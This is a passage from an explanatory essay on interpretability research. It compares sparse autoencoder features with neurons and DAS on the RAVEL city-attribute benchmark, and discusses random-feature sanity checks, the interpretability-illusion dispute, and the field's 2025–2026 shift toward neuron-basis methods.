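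RAVEL scores also depend on sparsity. They were highest above 400 active features per token, but researchers usually train SAEs with 20 to 200 because these tend to be easier to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that greater sparsity forces several concepts into each active feature. Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small averaged at most 71 active features per token, so they may have been at a disadvantage. Matryoshka SAEs often lost their lead over other designs above 200 active features, so their advantage is largest where RAVEL scores are lower overall.

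An SAE that scores better than other SAEs may still not score better than neurons. SAEBench's RAVEL ranking compares SAEs only with each other, and MIB did not include a Matryoshka SAE. All the SAEs in SAEBench beat single residual-stream dimensions at sparse probing, but sparse probing tests only whether a few features can detect a concept.

Model size may also affect which SAE looks best. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated their tests on Pythia-160M, which is about the same size as GPT-2 small, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on one measure of how well SAEs separate concepts. The researchers think small models may represent the tested concepts too weakly. If so, any ranking of SAEs based on GPT-2 small could have the same problem.

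End-to-end training has not solved the problem either. Another 2025 comparison found that end-to-end SAEs score lower on RAVEL, which fits the poor results of Apollo's SAEs on GPT-2 small. This makes sense because end-to-end training evaluates all of an SAE's features together, so no feature has to work when swapped separately.

### How well can random features do?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a high RAVEL score means that an SAE has found the features the model uses. They trained normal SAEs alongside versions that could not learn properly because parts of them were fixed at random values. If RAVEL reliably detects learned features, the normal SAEs should score much higher.

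In one version they froze the decoder, so each feature wrote a fixed random direction into the residual stream and only the encoder could learn when to activate it. In another they froze the encoder, so each feature responded to a random direction and the SAE could learn only the activation thresholds and the decoder. In the third they used a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move only as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above.

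They trained these SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, and the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have 73,728 features. The scores below are for layer 12, with a target of 160 active features per token. BatchTopK, a recent SAE design, keeps the largest feature activations across a whole batch of tokens. JumpReLU, another recent design, learns an activation threshold for each feature.

| Version | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
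|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Frozen encoder, uniformly random | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Frozen decoder, random but matched to the data | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder, random but matched to the data | 0.40 | 0.42 |

("Matched to the data" means that the random directions follow the overall spread of the model's real vectors.)

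Korznikov and colleagues emphasise the comparison between 0.73 and 0.72, but the soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. If r is a feature's random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, training can reach

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

The cosine between d and u is 0.6, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the constraint leaves a lot of room for learning. It may hardly limit training at first. In one normal JumpReLU SAE, most decoder directions still had a cosine of around 0.8 with their starting points after a tenth of training, even though its reconstructions were already almost as good as they would get.

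Giving the decoder less freedom lowers the score. For BatchTopK, it falls from 0.73 to 0.71 when the minimum cosine is 0.9, to 0.68 when it is 0.95, and to 0.56 when the decoder can't move at all. Korznikov and colleagues also made thirty comparisons between normal and constrained SAEs across three locations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Normal SAEs scored significantly higher in 20 of the 24 comparisons with fully frozen parts and in none of the six with soft-frozen decoders. So learning improves RAVEL scores, but most of the benefit comes from fairly small changes to the decoder.

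At the other two locations, layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the normal SAEs. A mask that copies everything or nothing would score about the same, so these SAEs probably separated very little, and their similar scores are not evidence either way on whether random features are as good as learned ones.

The frozen encoder at layer 12 is a more serious problem for RAVEL. If a trivial mask scores about 0.5 there too, an SAE with random activation patterns achieved more than half of the normal SAE's improvement over that score. The trained mask probably accounts for much of this improvement, because it uses labelled swaps to choose from 73,728 features. Some random features will happen to respond more strongly to Japanese cities than to French ones, and the mask can combine many of these even if none represents Japan.

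A high score therefore shows that some combination of an SAE's features can be used to change one attribute without much effect on the others, but not that the individual features correspond to the model's own concepts. This weakens claims based on good RAVEL results more than Chaudhary and Geiger's negative result, since their SAEs did poorly even with the same kind of help from a trained mask.

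In a 2026 audit, David Chanin found that RAVEL's disentangle score is repeatable, but he could not check it against ground truth. The results for frozen SAEs are compatible with his finding. Across three training runs, the score had a standard deviation of 0.05 for the normal BatchTopK SAE and 0.04 for the soft-frozen version. Both scores are fairly stable, but this doesn't show which SAE, if either, has found the model's real features.

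To check that, we would have to know the real features in advance. Korznikov and colleagues built vectors from 3,200 known directions and trained SAEs on them. When every direction was equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while a top-k SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. In a more realistic test, where some directions were much rarer than others, the top-k SAE recovered only 43 percent and the other designs 7 to 9 percent. RAVEL can't use vectors like these because it needs a language model that answers questions about cities, and nobody has a list of the true features of GPT-2 small or Gemma.

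## What does this mean for relying on unsupervised dictionary learning?

DAS learns its features for one pair of facts, while an SAE's features have to serve for every other question too. DAS should therefore be expected to do better on that pair. Chaudhary and Geiger allow for this by calling DAS a skyline, so scoring below DAS is not enough to count against SAEs.

Neurons are a fairer comparison for SAE features, because neither was designed for geography and both are selected with a mask trained on labelled data. The SAE mask also has far more features to choose from than there are neurons. If SAE training separates concepts, an SAE should at least beat neurons. In GPT-2 small no SAE clearly did, and in MIB's larger models SAEs did slightly worse than neurons on average.

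This answer is limited because the score doesn't measure how many features a mask uses or whether a person could understand them. An SAE that matched the neurons' score with five clearly labelled features would be much more useful than a mask that copies 89 percent of the dimensions. The results show no sign of such an SAE. At layer 1, the masks for OpenAI's SAE copied roughly two thirds of the active features for country and a third for continent. But mask training didn't penalize copying too many features, so a smaller selection might have worked.

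Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used a masking procedure to look for the smallest sufficient set of features in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features. For the country of a city, the procedure selected 12,900 features from a standard SAE, 3,654 from a Matryoshka SAE and 2,828 from a top-k SAE. Many of these features may stand for particular countries or cities, so the large counts are not unreasonable, but anyone looking for a single "country feature" would have to examine thousands.

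### Comparing SAEs with supervised dictionaries

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, made a more flexible comparison on another GPT-2 small task. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model relies on which name is repeated, which is not, and which comes first. Makelov and colleagues worry that the concepts in tests like the city one make sense to people but may not match the model's own computations. For this task, they had independent evidence that the concepts matched.

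They built a supervised dictionary simply by averaging. If a is the output of an attention head, the feature for "Mary" as the correct answer is

u_Mary = E[a | answer is Mary] − E[a]

which is the average output on prompts where Mary is the answer, minus the average over all prompts. To change the answer from Mary to John, they edit the output:

a_new = a − u_Mary + u_John

An SAE should not be penalised for representing the same information differently, for example with several "Mary" features that are active in different contexts. Makelov and colleagues therefore record the head outputs on a prompt whose answer really is John, and search for the few SAE features to remove or add that bring the original outputs closest to the recorded ones. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the same answer as it does with the recorded outputs. In the main comparison, the search may change only two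 features, the same number as the supervised edit.

This freedom leaves a loophole. An SAE with one feature for every combination of names and order could pass by exchanging a single feature, without having separated anything. So they also measure how much of the reconstruction each edit removes. For a feature with activation f_i and direction u_i, the share is

weight(i) = (f_i u_i) · (â − b) / ‖â − b‖²

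where â is the reconstruction and b is the SAE's constant offset. The shares add up to 1, and an edit that removes a share close to 1 has overwritten nearly everything. The hypothetical Tokyo feature has the same defect.

Standard SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary, but two newer designs, top-k and gated SAEs, were competitive with it. SAEs with fixed random decoders did much worse, so learning the features mattered. The abstract of the 2024 preprint had described SAEs as less successful than supervised features at controlling the model, but the newer designs changed that conclusion.

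Features learned without labels can therefore come close to supervised ones, at least under favourable conditions. The successful SAEs were trained on prompts from the task itself, and the top-k SAEs had exactly three active features, one for each attribute. Public SAEs have to handle all kinds of text. When Makelov and colleagues trained standard SAEs on web text, edits made with them were even less accurate than edits made with standard SAEs trained on the task, and their reconstructions preserved less of what the model needed. Bloom's SAE was also trained on web text and had a similar problem with city facts. The weak results on cities may therefore be due as much to general-purpose training as to the basic idea of an SAE.

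### Is DAS a sound yardstick?

If DAS could produce the right answers by a trick, its high score would not prove that there was anything for an SAE to find. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this could happen, with a toy network that has three hidden units. For an input x the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is

0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

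The output depends on the input only through the third unit, because the first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the units hold (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Suppose we swap along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which lies halfway between the first two units. The source is 4/√2 further along v than the base, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) and the units hold (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the swap had copied the source's input. Yet the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output, still holds 1. The swap takes the difference from the first unit, which has no influence on the output, and transfers it to the second, which is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

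They found a real case in GPT-2 small, again using the task about names. DAS found a direction among the hidden units of one MLP layer that removed 46.7 percent of the model's preference for the correct name. When they discarded the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the figure fell to 13.5 percent. Swapping all the hidden units together slightly strengthened the preference. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. It removed 140.7 percent of the preference, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. It still removed 127.5 percent without the part that has no effect on the relevant attention heads.

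Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because every update at a token has to pass through it, which leaves no route around the swap. The city test uses the residual stream, so this illusion is probably not the reason for DAS's high score. Makelov and colleagues' warning about overfitting is more relevant, because they found it to be a concern when DAS trained on only a few names, and the city test had only forty cities.

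Geiger and several other developers of DAS objected to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the same check to the third unit of the toy network, which both sides agree carries the input. Discarding the part of that direction that the output weights ignore gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so a correct explanation also fails the check. They see the unexpected routes as facts about how networks represent information, and think interpretability methods should find them.

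Wu and colleagues accept that DAS can overfit. They say it needs many training examples and separate test examples, and the city test only partly met that standard.

The dispute matters less for the ceiling than for claims about how GPT-2 small works. A ceiling only requires that some linear features can change the country without changing the continent. To claim that the model itself uses those features to keep the two facts separate, we also need evidence that the swap works through the model's normal computation.

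A ceiling also depends on how flexible the method is. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied maps from a network's internal states to the variables of a simple algorithm. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on the map. In their experiments, flexible non-linear maps reached 100 percent accuracy on swaps in the names task, even in language models with random weights.

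DAS avoids this problem because a rotation is linear. But that restriction assumes that the model stores the relevant information linearly. Where it doesn't, DAS may underestimate the best achievable score. It can only be a slight underestimate in GPT-2 small, but underestimation could be one reason for DAS's lower scores in MIB. The tie between neurons and the best SAE doesn't depend on the DAS score.

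### The comparisons that changed opinion in 2025

A test with forty cities is too small to prove much, but broader comparisons had similar results. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tested steering, which means changing a model's internal state so that it writes about a chosen concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, steering with SAE features averaged about 0.2, while asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.9.

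Hoang and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They removed the same SAE feature in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for possible next tokens changed. The changes rarely all pointed in about the same direction, as they would if the feature had one stable effect. Features for facts such as a city's country had more orderly effects than features for operations such as copying a word, but even these usually varied along several directions. A feature can therefore have a clear meaning and influence the output without being well suited to steering. The city test could not have shown this, because it copies feature values from a real prompt instead of adding a fixed vector.

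In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers that used SAE features with ordinary ones that used the model's raw activations. Across 113 datasets, they found no consistent advantage for SAEs, even when labels were few, unbalanced or incorrect, where good features ought to help most. This is compatible with the earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that single SAE features predict labels better than single dimensions. An ordinary classifier can combine all the dimensions, so it doesn't need any one of them to match the concept.

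Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025 that it would give SAE research lower priority. In its own tests, simple linear classifiers had detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on SAE features. In December, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider shift from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI.

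Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar move. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted away from its long-term programme of breaking models down into interpretable components. Among its reasons were the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and the worry that models' written reasoning will reveal less of their thinking. These are reasons to want useful results sooner, and they would apply even if SAEs worked well. Researchers are also still working on SAEs. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new variant and called SAEs "a valuable tool".

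### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

Steering towards a chosen concept, classifying labelled text and changing the country a model associates with a city all start with a known concept. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. DAS can't discover unknown concepts because it needs labels. An SAE can give researchers a list of features to look through, including some they might never have thought to test.

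The city test has little bearing on this use. A Tokyo feature would fail the test, but a researcher could still learn from it that the model represents Tokyo. The test becomes relevant when the researcher treats a discovered feature as a way to control the model. Someone might find a feature that is active for Asian cities, label it "Asia", and assume that switching it off would remove the model's knowledge of which continent those cities are in and nothing else. SAE features are a reasonable source of such hypotheses, but checking them requires an intervention.

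Some direct evidence also supports SAEs. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features with neurons in Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1 on five datasets and found that SAE features separated concepts better. For each unit, they measured separation as the Jensen–Shannon distance between its activation distributions for different concepts. This distance is zero when two distributions are identical.

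That is compatible with a tie on the city test. A feature active only for Tokyo perfectly separates Japan from France in this sense, and also Asia from Europe, but it would still fail the test.

Fereidouni and colleagues also tried interventions, and found that they could partly suppress a concept more precisely with SAEs than with neurons. This is better evidence for practical use, but suppressing a concept is easier than changing a city's country from France to Japan while keeping its continent as Europe.

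### The return to neurons

In late 2026 several researchers went further and questioned whether models need SAEs to be readable at all. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. He counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles" and estimated that about 90 percent of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function. He thinks many functions that seem unrelated developed from a single one. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself".

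*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, makes clear that these neurons are MLP units. Their interpretability therefore doesn't support the neuron baseline in the city test, which uses dimensions of the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 3,072 MLP units in each layer, and each can write to all 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so the units could all have clear meanings even if the dimensions had none.

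The evidence for MLP units is substantial. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

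Even if each unit is readable, a model may use many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

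Labelled examples are still useful with MLP neurons, as they were with SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected MLP neurons steer models about as well as trained methods, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

None of this work shows whether MLP units would separate a city's country from its continent better than SAE features do. Training masks over MLP units on the same swaps would test this directly, but the design would have to change. A swap in the residual stream can replace anything the model has computed at the city token so far, including the token's original embedding, while swapping MLP units changes only what those units add and leaves the base city's embedding in place. Cities whose names span several tokens would make a better test, because a single embedding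 is less likely to identify them. The experimenter would probably also have to swap units in several layers at once.
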